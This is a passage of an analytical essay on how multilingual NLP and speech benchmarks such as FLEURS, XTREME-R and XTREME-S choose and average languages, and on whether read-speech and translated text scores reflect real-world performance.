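The last three tests contain only languages from Eurasia. XCOPA has the widest geographic spread, but not as wide as the paper suggests. Ponti and colleagues give the maximum of the geography index as ln 6, or 1.79, which would put XCOPA's 1.67 close to the maximum. But their figures can be reproduced only with base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 2.58. Seven of XCOPA's 11 languages are from Eurasia.

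The family index also works badly for large suites, because the number of families grows much more slowly than the number of languages. FLEURS covers more families than XCOPA (17 versus 11), but its index is only 17/102, or 0.17.

None of the three indices measures how far apart the languages in a set are. Ploeger and colleagues measure this with the mean pairwise syntactic distance, which is the average grammatical distance between all pairs of languages in the set. Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. The first two distances differ much more than the last two, so the measure is better at detecting close relatives than at separating distant languages.

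Their other measure is the share of grammatical features for which a set of languages includes every possible value. For example, Grambank, a database of grammars, records whether a language has definite or specific articles. Galician has a word for "the" and Georgian does not, so a set with both languages would include both values.

Ploeger and colleagues applied these measures to published research. They searched for papers whose title or abstract mentioned typological diversity, which means variety in the structure of languages, and found 110 that claimed it for the languages they used. The papers did not share a definition of the term, and many gave no justification for the claim. Others counted language families or listed a few grammatical features, usually after they had chosen the languages. Four did not name their languages.

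The median paper used 11 languages. English, German, Russian and Finnish each appeared in more than half the papers, while no language from the Americas appeared in more than ten papers. The mean distance between languages in a set averaged 0.64 and varied a good deal among small sets. It was lowest for a set of English, French and Spanish, and highest for one of North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh.

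Larger sets of languages covered more grammatical features, but the gain flattened at about 40 languages. Sets of 30 or more all had mean distances between 0.6 and 0.7, since the languages that are easiest to add are usually relatives of those already there. MKQA, a question-answering test, has 25 languages, more than twice the median, but its mean distance is 0.61, slightly below average. It includes six Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian).

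### What grouping does to an average

If a set has many similar languages, one remedy is to group similar languages, average within each group, and then average across groups, so that each group counts equally. The word error rates that FireRedAudio's developers published for FLEURS show how much this can change the average. The five languages here were chosen to make the effect easy to see.

| | Family | FireRedAudio | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
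|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galician | Indo-European | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Bosnian | Indo-European | 8.3 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Icelandic | Indo-European | 21.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Afrikaans | Indo-European | 15.7 | 12.2 | 15.2 |
| Georgian | Kartvelian | 15.3 | 25.3 | 7.3 |
| **Average of five languages** | | 13.1 | 10.4 | 8.1 |
| **Average of two families** | | 14.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 |

Georgian counts for a fifth of the plain average, but for half when the language families count equally. Weighting the families equally raises Qwen's error rate from 10.4% to 16.0%, which puts it behind FireRedAudio instead of ahead of it. Gemini's error rate falls slightly, because it does better in Georgian than it does on average in the four Indo-European languages.

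Ploeger and colleagues did this for XTREME-R, but grouped the languages by how they inflect words, that is, whether they add grammatical markers mostly at the end of a word (suffixes) or at the beginning (prefixes). The largest drop was in a retrieval task, in which a model has to find a sentence's translation in a pool of sentences. These are the results for XLM-R, one of the models they compared:

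| Type of inflection | Languages | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly suffixing | 28 | 82.1 |
| Weakly suffixing | 3 | 76.4 |
| Few prefixes or suffixes | 3 | 77.4 |
| Equally prefixing and suffixing | 1 | 58.6 |
| Weakly prefixing | 1 | 31.3 |
| Strongly prefixing | 0 | none |
| No data on inflection | 5 | 63.7 |

The plain average of the 41 languages is 77.3, and the average of the six groups is 64.9. (The paper describes the languages without inflection data as excluded, but the published figure includes them as a group. Without them it would be 65.2.)

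Most of the drop comes from two languages that are each alone in their group. The weakly prefixing one is probably Swahili. Its weight rises from 2.4% in the plain average to 16.7% in the grouped one, while the weight of each strongly suffixing language falls to 0.6%. One language is weak evidence about a type of grammar, and Swahili also has far less text online than most of the 28 suffixing languages, which may explain its low score better than its prefixes do. The grouped average of 64.9 is therefore no truer than the plain average of 77.3, but the gap between them shows how much the plain average depends on suffixing languages.

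Averages on other tasks changed much less. XLM-R's average stayed at 77.2 on XQuAD and rose from 72.7 to 73.3 on MLQA, while mT5's average on TyDiQA rose from 81.9 to 83.7. XQuAD and MLQA have no prefixing languages, so regrouping could not show how well a model performs on them. No task in XTREME-R includes a strongly prefixing language, so no method of averaging its scores can measure performance on such languages.

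*A note on evaluating multilingual benchmarks* (Anastasopoulos, 2019) gives an example in which regrouping reverses a result. It compares two sentence parsers, UDify and UDPipe, on eight collections of parsed sentences. Five are in Czech, two are in Polish and one is in North Sámi, a Uralic language of northern Scandinavia.

| How the scores are averaged | UDify | UDPipe |
|---|---|---|
| Over the eight collections | 88.4 | 87.6 |
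| Over the three languages | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| Over the two families | 79.3 | 82.5 |

UDify is ahead only because Czech counts five times. Anastasopoulos chose the eight collections to exaggerate the effect, but also recalculated the results of three real competitions, and the order of the systems changed somewhat in each. In one, on analysing word forms, the top two swapped places, though the new winner had used extra data. In another, on producing inflected forms, the averages went up, with the winner's score rising from 58.8 to 62.5 when each language counted equally and to 72.6 when each family did.

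### Choosing languages by their grammar

Regrouping can only reweight the languages a suite already has. A second study, *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024), sets out a way of choosing which languages to include.

They do not rely on language families, because families are a poor guide to grammar. For 32% of the languages in Grambank, the language with the most similar grammar belongs to a different family. Their method instead works directly from the database:

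1. Describe each language by its answers to 209 yes-or-no questions about grammar, and drop languages for which more than a quarter of the answers are missing.
2. Calculate the distance between every two languages from the questions that have answers for both, and scale it up to allow for the missing ones.
3. Start with the language that is furthest from all the others in total, and add the one furthest from it.
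4. Keep adding languages until the sample is large enough, using one of two rules.

The MaxSum rule adds the language with the largest total distance from those already chosen. This produces a variety sample, full of unusual languages, but some of them may resemble each other. MaxMin adds the language whose nearest neighbour in the sample is furthest away. This spreads the languages out more evenly, as in a probability sample. If Portuguese were already in the sample, MaxMin would add Galician very late.

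With either rule, about 20 languages are enough to cover nearly all the grammatical features.

To see whether this gives more realistic averages, Ploeger and colleagues used results from two tasks. In one, a model sorted Bible verses into six topics in 1,506 languages. In the other, the translation model NLLB-200 translated into English from 89 languages that use the Latin alphabet. They then drew samples of 20 languages in several ways and compared each sample's average with the average for all the languages. The "convenience" samples use the languages that appear most often in papers claiming diversity.

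| Sample of 20 languages | Bible topics (XLM-R Large) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 59.7 | 46.6 |
| Random | 12.4 | 34.7 |
| Random, spread over families | 8.6 | 32.7 |
| MaxMin | 13.6 | 31.5 |
| MaxSum | 5.9 | 30.1 |
| **All languages** | **10.1** | **32.7** |

The convenience sample gives a score almost six times too high on topic classification and 14 BLEU points too high on translation. The first gap is so large because XLM-R's pre-training covered only about 100 languages, so it barely works in most of the 1,506. The paper calls this score accuracy, but guessing among six topics would usually do better than 10%, so it is probably a stricter measure. The translation result is stronger evidence, since NLLB-200 was built for about 200 languages.

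Most of the improvement comes from not using the convenient languages. The more elaborate rules did not clearly beat simpler ones at matching the overall average. Random draws from different families came closest on translation and also did well on Bible topics, but those figures are averages of ten draws. A single draw on translation typically missed by about 1.2 points, the same as MaxMin. The main advantage of MaxMin and MaxSum is that they give the same sample every time, and MaxSum's sample is deliberately pessimistic.

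This also makes it hard to say how much grammar matters. The convenient languages have more similar grammars than the others, but they also have far more data, and either could explain their high scores. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* reports a pattern that fits the second explanation. It machine-translated four tests into 198 languages and ran three models on them. Scores on the usual high-resource languages represented other high-resource languages fairly well, but scores on the usual low-resource languages overestimated performance on the others. Machine translation is worse in languages with little data, so faulty test questions may account for some of that gap.

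Adding a language can make a small test much more diverse but hardly changes the diversity of a large one. Ploeger and colleagues found that Tariana, an Arawakan language of north-west Brazil, would most increase the diversity of FloRes-200, a translation test in about 200 languages, but adding it raised their entropy score only from 0.717 to 0.721. They do not suggest that every benchmark should include Tariana, since designers must also consider what speakers want and whether anyone can label the data.

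### Three averages for one speech model

Speech recognition reports in 2026 still depend on the same choice. iFlytek's *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), published in October by the Chinese speech technology company, splits the FLEURS languages into three groups and gives an average error rate for each:

- The core group has 14 major languages, including English, Mandarin, Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese.
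- The extended group has 20 more, including Polish, Bengali, Kazakh and Swahili.
- The additional group has 64, including Galician, Danish, Yoruba, Wolof and Oromo.

The last two rows of this table combine the groups, with each language counting equally.

| FLEURS languages | Spark-Audio | Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core (14) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
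| Extended (20) | 6.3 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Additional (64) | 31.9 | 39.0 | 28.7 | 20.1 |
| Core and extended (34) | 4.9 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| All three groups (98) | 22.5 | 28.5 | 20.6 | 15.3 |

Spark-Audio's error rate is 11 times as high in the additional group as in the core group. A company could truthfully report a FLEURS average of 2.8%, 4.9% or 22.5% for the same model.

The 31.9% average error rate is for a group that includes Danish, Finnish, Norwegian and Hebrew as well as low-resource languages. Error rates in Wolof or Oromo are probably a good deal higher.

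Four FLEURS languages are missing from all three groups. iFlytek left out Hausa and Sorani Kurdish because some rival systems had anomalous results in them. The report does not explain why Georgian and Oriya are missing.

The gap between groups was much smaller in 2022. If the seven regions in the XTREME-S results count equally, the speech-only baseline's average character error rate rises only from 14.1% to about 15.3%, or about 16% if the East Asian figure is wrong, as it seems to be. Regions are a cruder grouping than iFlytek's, and iFlytek mixes word and character error rates. But the XTREME-S limit on labelled speech probably narrowed the gap too, since the choice of languages matters less when each has the same amount of labelled data. If developers can use any data, a suite of well-resourced languages mostly measures how a model does where data is plentiful.

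### What the benchmarks cover between them

One suite's gaps would matter less if other suites filled them. In an audit published in October 2026, Uppadhyay and colleagues checked whether this happens across 51 text benchmarks. They used a language model to extract details from each benchmark's paper, then verified the results by hand. Because 22 of the benchmarks reuse other people's datasets, the team counted each dataset once, for a total of 242.

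Together, the datasets cover 219 languages, but very unevenly. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets. According to the audit's main figure, more than a third of the languages appear in only one. If that dataset is misleading, there is no second one to expose the problem.

The languages come from 29 families, but 83 of them (38%) are Indo-European. That family contains only about 6% of the world's languages, although nearly half of all people speak one as their first language. Indo-European is therefore heavily over-represented if the average is meant to describe a typical language, but slightly under-represented if it is meant to describe a typical speaker. Benchmark descriptions rarely specify which is intended, and a plain average over languages describes neither, because it weights every language equally but most of the languages included are relatively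 well-resourced.

Benchmarks cover 62 languages from Sub-Saharan Africa, more than from any other region, mainly because some benchmarks are devoted to African languages. Coverage is much lower for the Americas, with 14 languages, and Oceania, with two of the more than 1,400 spoken there.

Counting languages also hides how few kinds of task they are tested on. In the audit, 65% of the languages are in Joshi's classes 0 and 1, the low-resource end, but the datasets for most of these languages test only one to three kinds of task. For class 0, 29% of dataset-language pairs test translation and 25% test sentiment or other classification. Coding, safety and instruction following account for about 1% each.

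A model's average score across all tests in Spanish measures different abilities from its average across all tests in a class 0 language, because the Spanish average will include maths and coding, while the other may consist of a single translation test.

### Whether this matters when a suite only compares models

Defenders of these suites can reply that the suites were built to show which of two models is better, not to sample the world's languages, and that giving both models the same test is enough for this. Anastasopoulos partly agrees, and thinks an uneven set of languages probably does little harm if researchers only want to compare methods. The problem starts when they claim a system is universal or independent of language.

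The XTREME-R results support this defence. Regrouping by inflection did not change the order of the models in any of the ten tasks, even in retrieval, where scores fell by 12 points. XLM-R beat mBERT by a wide margin in nearly every task, so no reasonable choice of languages would have changed the ranking. The two were close only in name recognition, where XLM-R's lead shrank from 1.8 points to 0.3.

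The defence fails when models are good at different languages. Spark-Audio ranks first of the four systems on the core and extended groups, but third on all 98 languages, well behind Gemini. A buyer who went by the 34-language average would pick Spark-Audio, which would probably be a mistake for users who speak Igbo or Lao. Similarly, in the competition on inflected forms, the winning system averaged 32% accuracy in seven Uralic languages, while a simpler baseline that came second overall averaged 61%.

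Conneau and colleagues presented XTREME-S as a guide to how well models generalise, which is also a claim about languages outside the suite. To support that claim, they would need to show that scores in the chosen languages predict scores in others. Evidence from Bible verses and translation suggests that scores in convenient languages do not.

Publishing a result for every language avoids much of this trouble, because readers can calculate whichever average they need. FireRedAudio's developers did so for all 102 FLEURS languages. iFlytek gives only group averages for most of them, so a Galician speaker cannot tell whether Spark-Audio's error rate in Galician is closer to the core group's average of 2.8% or the 31.9% average of the group that includes Galician.

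## Whether speech scores hold outside read, translated sentences

Even a published error rate for Galician would show only how well a model transcribes formal sentences translated from English and read aloud. FLEURS recordings contain no interruptions, regional dialect or mid-sentence switches to Spanish. The sentences also contain many names and technical terms that seldom come up in conversation. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for XTREME-S*, which documents the scoring software, warns that the focus on read speech leads to "a mismatch between performance obtained in a read-speech setting" and performance in noisier conditions, such as live use.

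Most tests on natural speech confirm the mismatch. In a few low-resource languages, however, models do worse on FLEURS than on conversation.

### Reading aloud in a language that people rarely read

Wolof is mainly a spoken language, and schools in Senegal do not teach its standard spelling. *Cross-lingual Matryoshka Representation Learning across Speech and Text* (Sy, Doucouré and colleagues, 2026) compares the Wolof recordings in FLEURS with Kallaama, a collection of natural conversations. The FLEURS readers spoke 7.5 characters a second and the Kallaama speakers 16.9. Sy and colleagues interpret the slow pace as a sign of hesitation, which they also heard in the clips. The FLEURS recordings were about 25 decibels quieter than Kallaama's.

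Recordings like these can make a model look worse than it is. Sy and colleagues built a system that takes a spoken Wolof query and searches for matching French documents. Scored from 0 to 100 on how high it ranked the right documents, it got 69.9 with Kallaama queries and 57.9 with FLEURS queries. An older system that works from written Wolof scored 58.0 and 56.0. The two sets of queries seem about equally hard as text, so most of the 12-point gap probably comes from the speech. Poor recordings may not be the only cause, because the new system had trained mostly on spontaneous speech.

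For *FLEURS-Kobani*, Jaff and Mohammadamini (2026) recorded the FLEURS sentences in Northern Kurdish, which the original dataset lacks, and had similar trouble. Many of their 31 readers, based in northern Syria, had studied Kurdish only as an optional subject from the seventh grade. The readers stumbled over abbreviations and foreign names and recorded on their own phones. Jaff and Mohammadamini rejected 2,735 of the 7,897 recordings.

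Their experiments also suggest that a FLEURS score partly depends on how closely a model's training data resembles FLEURS. They fine-tuned Whisper on 68 hours of other read sentences in Northern Kurdish and got a word error rate of 37.0% on the new test set. Fine-tuning on less than 14 hours of their own recordings gave nearly the same result, 38.1%, and using both gave 28.1%. Their recordings may have helped partly because the test voices were familiar. The original FLEURS keeps test speakers out of the training set, but here at least 25 of the 26 test readers were also in it.

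### The same systems on YouTube speech

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison. It contains 20 hours of YouTube speech for each of 14 languages and regional varieties: Japanese, Korean, Indonesian, Malay, Filipino, Vietnamese, Thai and the Arabic of seven countries. Most of it is spontaneous conversation, with background noise and some overlapping voices. The videos are from the past year, so the systems are less likely to have trained on them.

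Tu and colleagues also ran 12 of their systems on FLEURS in eight of the 14 languages. The table shows results for Google's Chirp 3 and a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Omnilingual ASR. It gives character error rates for Japanese and Korean and word error rates for the other languages.

| Language | Chirp 3: FLEURS | Chirp 3: YouTube | Omnilingual ASR: FLEURS | Omnilingual ASR: YouTube |
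|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 3.2 | 9.6 | 12.2 | 19.6 |
| Thai | 10.4 | 17.5 | 8.6 | 30.7 |
| Korean | 4.3 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 26.8 |
| Indonesian | 3.4 | 20.0 | 10.2 | 37.9 |
| Filipino | 6.6 | 28.2 | 12.1 | 45.0 |
| Malay | 3.9 | 29.0 | 11.5 | 68.8 |
| Arabic (Egypt) | 14.2 | 42.7 | 7.8 | 52.4 |
| Japanese | 3.8 | 36.2 | 11.0 | 58.7 |

Both systems make more errors on YouTube than on FLEURS in every language, and Chirp 3's largest rise is in Japanese, a language with abundant data. Reading aloud cannot be the whole reason FLEURS is easier, because Chirp 3 has a character error rate of 24.9% in Japanese on Common Voice, which also consists of read sentences. Japanese writers can often spell the same word in different characters, so some of those errors may be acceptable spellings.

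The ranking of systems also changes. For Egypt, Omnilingual ASR and Whisper rank first and second of the 12 systems on FLEURS, but sixth and tenth on YouTube. FLEURS recorded its Arabic readers in Egypt, but they read Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that few people use in conversation. The single Arabic score in FLEURS also can't reflect differences between dialects. On YouTube, the error rate of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus ranges from 13.8% for Syrian Arabic to 51.3% for Moroccan.

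### African languages

*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested models on WAXAL, a collection in which speakers of 19 African languages talk freely about pictures. Six of the languages are also in FLEURS. The table gives word error rates on FLEURS first and on WAXAL second. The first two models are the largest Omnilingual ASR model and MMS, an earlier Meta model for more than 1,100 languages. Neither was trained on WAXAL. The third is a small Omnilingual model that Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned on WAXAL separately for each language.

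| Language | Omnilingual ASR (7 billion) | MMS (1 billion) | Small model fine-tuned on WAXAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 15.9 / 34.1 | 27.7 / 50.5 | 22.3 / 25.0 |
| Fula | 43.6 / 52.7 | 47.7 / 55.5 | 51.8 / 38.7 |
| Lingala | 12.1 / 35.3 | 15.1 / 29.5 | 23.4 / 30.1 |
| Shona | 15.2 / 25.4 | 23.5 / 33.3 | 31.9 / 21.3 |
| Luganda | 41.6 / 31.9 | 41.1 / 32.2 | 51.3 / 11.2 |
| Oromo | 59.8 / 44.6 | 65.9 / 31.9 | 71.2 / 20.7 |

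The first two models do better on read speech in Amharic, Fula, Lingala and Shona, as expected. In Luganda and Oromo they do better on spontaneous speech, and the fine-tuned model does much better.

The Oromo result suggests that FireRedAudio, Qwen and Gemini all had error rates near 67% partly because of the test set. Models can clearly transcribe Oromo better than that. The FLEURS test has only 41 Oromo clips, too few for a precise figure, but MMS's 34-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

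Fine-tuning on spontaneous speech also made models worse at transcribing read speech. The small Omnilingual model's average error rate on the six FLEURS languages rose from 36.7% to 42.0% after it was fine-tuned on WAXAL. Olufemi and colleagues suggest that read speech is closer to what these models were originally trained on, which may include FLEURS itself.

*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) compared speech recognition on an older collection of mostly read speech and on unscripted recordings in 14 African languages. Omnilingual ASR's average word error rate rose from 27.2% on the older collection to 32.2% on the unscripted recordings, but the change varied by language. The rate doubled in Hausa, from 25.0% to 50.2%, and halved in Kinyarwanda, from 22.2% to 10.4%. Gemini 3 Flash's average fell from 36.8% to 32.1%.

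Awobade and colleagues suspect that some of the conversational data, or very similar data, was in the models' training. If so, switching to natural speech does not prevent test contamination. Their own company's model, Sahara-v2, had the lowest average on both collections. They also used their best-performing model to find suspect recordings in the conversational data, then listened to these and removed the bad ones, which may have slightly favoured that model.

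### Indian languages

In *Vividh-ASR*, Juvekar, Manohar and colleagues (2026) separated Hindi and Malayalam speech into tiers, including studio recordings, news broadcasts and spontaneous speech. They tested IndicWhisper, a version of Whisper that other researchers had fine-tuned mostly on read speech. They then trained their own version of the same size, starting with more than 500 hours of spontaneous speech per language.

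| Model | Hindi: studio | Hindi: spontaneous | Malayalam: studio | Malayalam: spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicWhisper | 16.2 | 39.9 | 33.0 | 66.1 |
| Trained on spontaneous speech first | 16.1 | 24.9 | 31.7 | 46.2 |

The two models score almost equally on studio recordings but differ by 15 points in Hindi and 20 in Malayalam on other recordings. Juvekar and colleagues call IndicWhisper's weakness there "studio-bias".

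Phone calls are even closer to everyday use. For *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) recorded 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations in 15 languages from nearly 37,000 people. Models with low error rates on FLEURS often did much worse on the calls, particularly in languages with long, complex words. The researchers keep most of the test set private so that developers cannot tune their models to it.

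Sarvam Audio, an Indian commercial system, had the lowest error rates in most of the 15 languages. Its word error rate was 5.0% in Hindi, 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili. Tens of millions of people speak Bhojpuri and Maithili, which are related to Hindi, but neither is in FLEURS. Error rates also varied with location, averaging about 4% across models in one northern district and 44% in a district in Kerala. For Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far from their home region, the rates were 55% to 65%.

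Tests of natural speech can also overstate the gap. *Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared field recordings with clips from internet videos in India's 22 official languages. The word error rate of Amazon's transcription service rose from 12.2% on the field recordings to 36.8% on the clips. But the team had chosen difficult clips, such as those that three recognisers transcribed differently, so this result is closer to a worst case than to typical use. The field recordings allow a fairer comparison because they include both read and conversational speech from the same project. On these, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose from 22% for read speech to nearly 39% for conversational speech.

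### Scripture as the only data

For many small languages, the only available recordings are of the Bible or other religious texts. The training data for MMS includes such recordings for about 1,300 languages, and the training data for XEUS includes them for more than 4,000. Developers therefore often have to test on the same kind of speech they trained on.

Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, investigated how much such tests overstate a model's ability. For speech models that had never trained on transcripts, they fitted a linear function from each model's internal representation of a recording to a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning. They counted how often the function's output was closer to the correct sentence's representation than to any other in the test.

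The experiment covered FLEURS in 40 languages and New Testament recordings in 48, with a separate function for each language. XEUS found the right sentence 33% of the time on FLEURS and 60% on the Bible. WavLM, which was trained only on English speech, found it 13% of the time on the non-English part of FLEURS and 48% on the Bible. WavLM's Bible score is higher than XEUS's FLEURS score, though WavLM is very unlikely to have known the languages better.

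The gap probably arises because the Bible recordings have a single reader per language, who appears in both the training and test verses. The function can therefore pick up on that person's voice, habits and microphone, which it cannot do in FLEURS. When Krahn and Fosler-Lussier fitted the function on other languages, and so on other voices, the Bible scores of the models that had not trained on transcripts fell below the score WavLM had reached. The size of the gap is approximate because the two collections share only 12 languages and their texts are very different.

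This experiment measured meaning rather than transcription, but a recogniser could also benefit from a familiar reader. That is a reason for caution about Keren and colleagues' very low error rates in Amazonian languages, which are based largely on the religious readings in MMS-lab. Error rates might be much higher for a villager telling a story.

### How scoring rules change the result

Scoring rules can raise or lower an error rate as much as a change of recordings can. Before scoring, researchers usually clean up the reference transcript and the model's so that differences in capitals or punctuation do not count as mistakes. OpenAI released a routine for this with Whisper. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024) found in *What is lost in Normalization?* that this routine damages text in Indian scripts.

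Hindi writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, puts these signs in a class called "marks". For languages other than English, Whisper's routine replaces every mark with a space. Finnish survives because Unicode has single characters for letters such as *ä*. Hindi does not, as the sentence "This is an example" shows:

| | Hindi text | Words |
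|---|---|---|
| Before clean-up | यह एक उदाहरण है | 4 |
| After clean-up | यह एक उद हरण ह | 5 |

Suppose a model gets one word wrong in a four-word sentence, writing हैं ("are") where the speaker said है ("is"). The word error rate should be 25%, but the routine reduces both words to ह, so the transcripts match and the error rate is 0%. The routine also reduces हूँ ("am") to ह.

Manohar and colleagues measured the routine's effect on FLEURS scores, using versions of Whisper fine-tuned for each language. It lowered the word error rate by 4.5 points in English and 3.2 in Finnish, mostly through legitimate changes such as removing punctuation. The rate fell by 10.7 points in Hindi, 21.3 in Tamil and 34.1 in Malayalam. Meta used the same routine for MMS, as did other developers, so published error rates for Indian languages may be far too low.

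Accepting only one spelling has the opposite effect, as it does in Occitan, because many English words that Indian speakers use have no standard spelling in local scripts. For *Vimarsha*, 133 annotators listed every acceptable spelling, about 1.5 per word on average, and a model gets credit for any of them. Bhogale and colleagues say that an earlier method of this kind lowered error rates by 6.3 points across the 22 languages. Ignoring differences of script helps less when the transcript is bad. *SN-WER* (2026) does this, and it lowered Whisper's word error rate in Odia only from 113% to 102%.

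The choice of unit can even remove the apparent gap between a high-resource and a low-resource language. Chen and colleagues scored the same kind of recogniser on the English and Yoruba parts of FLEURS in three ways:

| Error rate | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 51.1 | 78.8 |
| Characters | 16.7 | 30.5 |
| Features of each sound | 14.4 | 15.1 |

Yoruba is far behind the other language when scored by words, but almost level with it when scored by sound features. Part of the difference between the two measures is tone, which changes the meaning of Yoruba words and which Yoruba spelling marks with accents. The recogniser's error rate on tones was 37.2%. A Yoruba speaker may need the tones to tell words apart, so the feature score does not show that the transcripts were usable.

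### Whether the gap is wider for low-resource languages

If accuracy consistently fell more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones when the speech became natural, a good FLEURS score would be weaker evidence of real ability in Wolof than in German. The evidence is mixed, partly because absolute and relative losses can rank languages differently. From studio to spontaneous speech, IndicWhisper's error rate rises by 24 points in Hindi and by 33 in Malayalam, which has less data than Hindi. But the relative increase is larger in Hindi, where the error rate grows to two and a half times its studio level, than in Malayalam, where it doubles.

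The other comparisons do not follow the amount of data either. Chirp 3 loses more accuracy in Japanese than in Malay, Filipino or Thai, while Luganda and Oromo show the opposite pattern. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports a steeper drop from reading to conversation for African speakers than on Western benchmarks, but all of its speech is in English. It finds a wider gap for accents that models have had less training on, which may or may not be true of whole languages.

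The gap between read and conversational speech seems harder to close in low-resource languages. According to *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), models reach low error rates on read speech with few hours of data but need more for conversation. XTREME-S allows ten hours per language, which may therefore be enough for a decent FLEURS score but too little for phone calls. A model that Juvekar and colleagues trained on more than 500 hours of spontaneous Malayalam still got 46% of the words wrong.

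Keren and colleagues got large improvements from modest amounts of new recordings. But they report character error rates, which are not comparable, and at those rates many words would still be wrong.

The clearest sign that scores on read speech can miss a weakness comes from Malay, which is so close to Indonesian that speakers of one can largely understand the other. Tu and colleagues report scores in both languages for 11 of the systems they tested. On FLEURS, the median system's word error rate is only about one point higher in Malay than in Indonesian. On YouTube it is 19 points higher, and all 11 systems do worse in Malay. The systems may have learned formal Malay largely from Indonesian, which would help little with the way Malaysians talk to each other. The Malay videos may also have been harder, for instance because Malaysians often mix in English.

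If the first explanation is right, Galician could have the same problem despite its low FLEURS error rates, but none of these natural speech tests includes Galician.

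## Whether text scores reflect knowledge of the language

A speech recogniser has to transcribe speech, so it can't do well in Galician without some knowledge of how Galician is written. A language model taking a multiple-choice test in Galician only has to pick a letter. If it can work out roughly what a question means, it can find the answer with knowledge and reasoning learned mostly from English text, so its score may overstate its knowledge of Galician. Scores can also be too low, because some test methods miss part of a model's knowledge.

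### How English can supply the answer

Suppose a Galician maths test includes the question *Ana ten 12 mazás e come 5. Cantas lle quedan?* ("Ana has 12 apples and eats 5. How many does she have left?"). The model has to read the question, subtract 5 from 12 and write "7". Knowing Portuguese and Spanish helps with the reading, since *come* means "eats" in all three languages and *mazás* looks like Portuguese *maçãs* and Spanish *manzanas*. The subtraction is the same in every language, and the model has probably learned it mostly from English. If the question were in Georgian, the model would need to have learned from Georgian text that *vashli* means "apple", but it could subtract just as well.

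Knowing Portuguese should therefore raise a model's scores in Galician but not in Georgian. Knowing English should raise its scores in both languages, as long as it can read them, but English helps much less when a Galician speaker wants the model to write a letter in Galician.

Both kinds of help seem to show up in models' answers. For *MUBENCH*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate 12 English tests into 61 languages, so that every language has the same questions. They measured consistency, the share of questions on which a model picks the same option in two languages, right or wrong. On a test of simple facts, GPT-4o's answers in other languages matched its English answers 74.7% of the time, compared with an average of 66.2% for all pairs of languages. Most other tests showed a smaller difference in the same direction, but it was reversed on graduate-level science questions.

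Differences in accuracy explain part of this pattern. Models get more questions right in English, and their answers in two languages agree more often when most are right in both. When Han and colleagues divided consistency by accuracy to allow for this, they still found strong agreement within families such as Romance, Slavic and Dravidian, and agreement between English and languages in most other families.

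They also tested more directly how English can raise a score in another language. They trained small models on 500 billion word pieces of English and Chinese text. One model got nine times as much English as Chinese. When they replaced 10 billion of its word pieces with English passages paired with Chinese translations, it did about as well in Chinese as a model whose training text was half Chinese. Chinese is unrelated to English, so the improvement can't come from shared vocabulary or ancestry. But Chinese is a high-resource language, and few low-resource languages have that much translated text.

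### Translating there and back

Skorobogat and colleagues found in April 2026 that MT-AIME24 and INCLUDE rank models much as English tests do, but not as users do on LMArena. They also sorted one model's mistakes by hand in 11 languages. In French, Russian and Thai, every maths mistake was a reasoning failure, meaning the model had understood the problem but couldn't solve it.

Round-trip translation is their alternative. It ranked the six model versions in their study almost exactly as users did, with a correlation of 0.94. It works as follows:

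1. The model translates an English passage into another language, then from that language into a third, and so on through four languages.
2. It translates the result back into English.
3. A second model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the two English texts. It takes off one point for an awkward phrase, five for a change in meaning and 25 for a serious loss, such as invented content.
4. The passage passes if it keeps at least 80 points out of 100. A model's score is the percentage of passages that pass.

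The test doesn't require a correct Guarani translation for comparison, and the judge only needs to know English. It has 200 passages, including research abstracts, slang, and sentences whose meaning depends on politeness or hints. Each passage goes through eight chains of languages. The African chain is Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American chain is Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

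| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The chains exaggerate the gap between languages. Each chain involves five translations, and a serious error in any of them can make the passage fail. If errors are independent and each translation has a 90% chance of preserving the meaning, 59% of passages (0.9⁵) would pass, which is Gemini's average over the African and South American chains. Its 97% average on the high-resource chains corresponds to a success rate of 99.4% per translation. A drop from about 99% to 90% per translation could therefore explain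 the whole gap. We also can't tell from the score whether Hausa or Amharic caused a failure.

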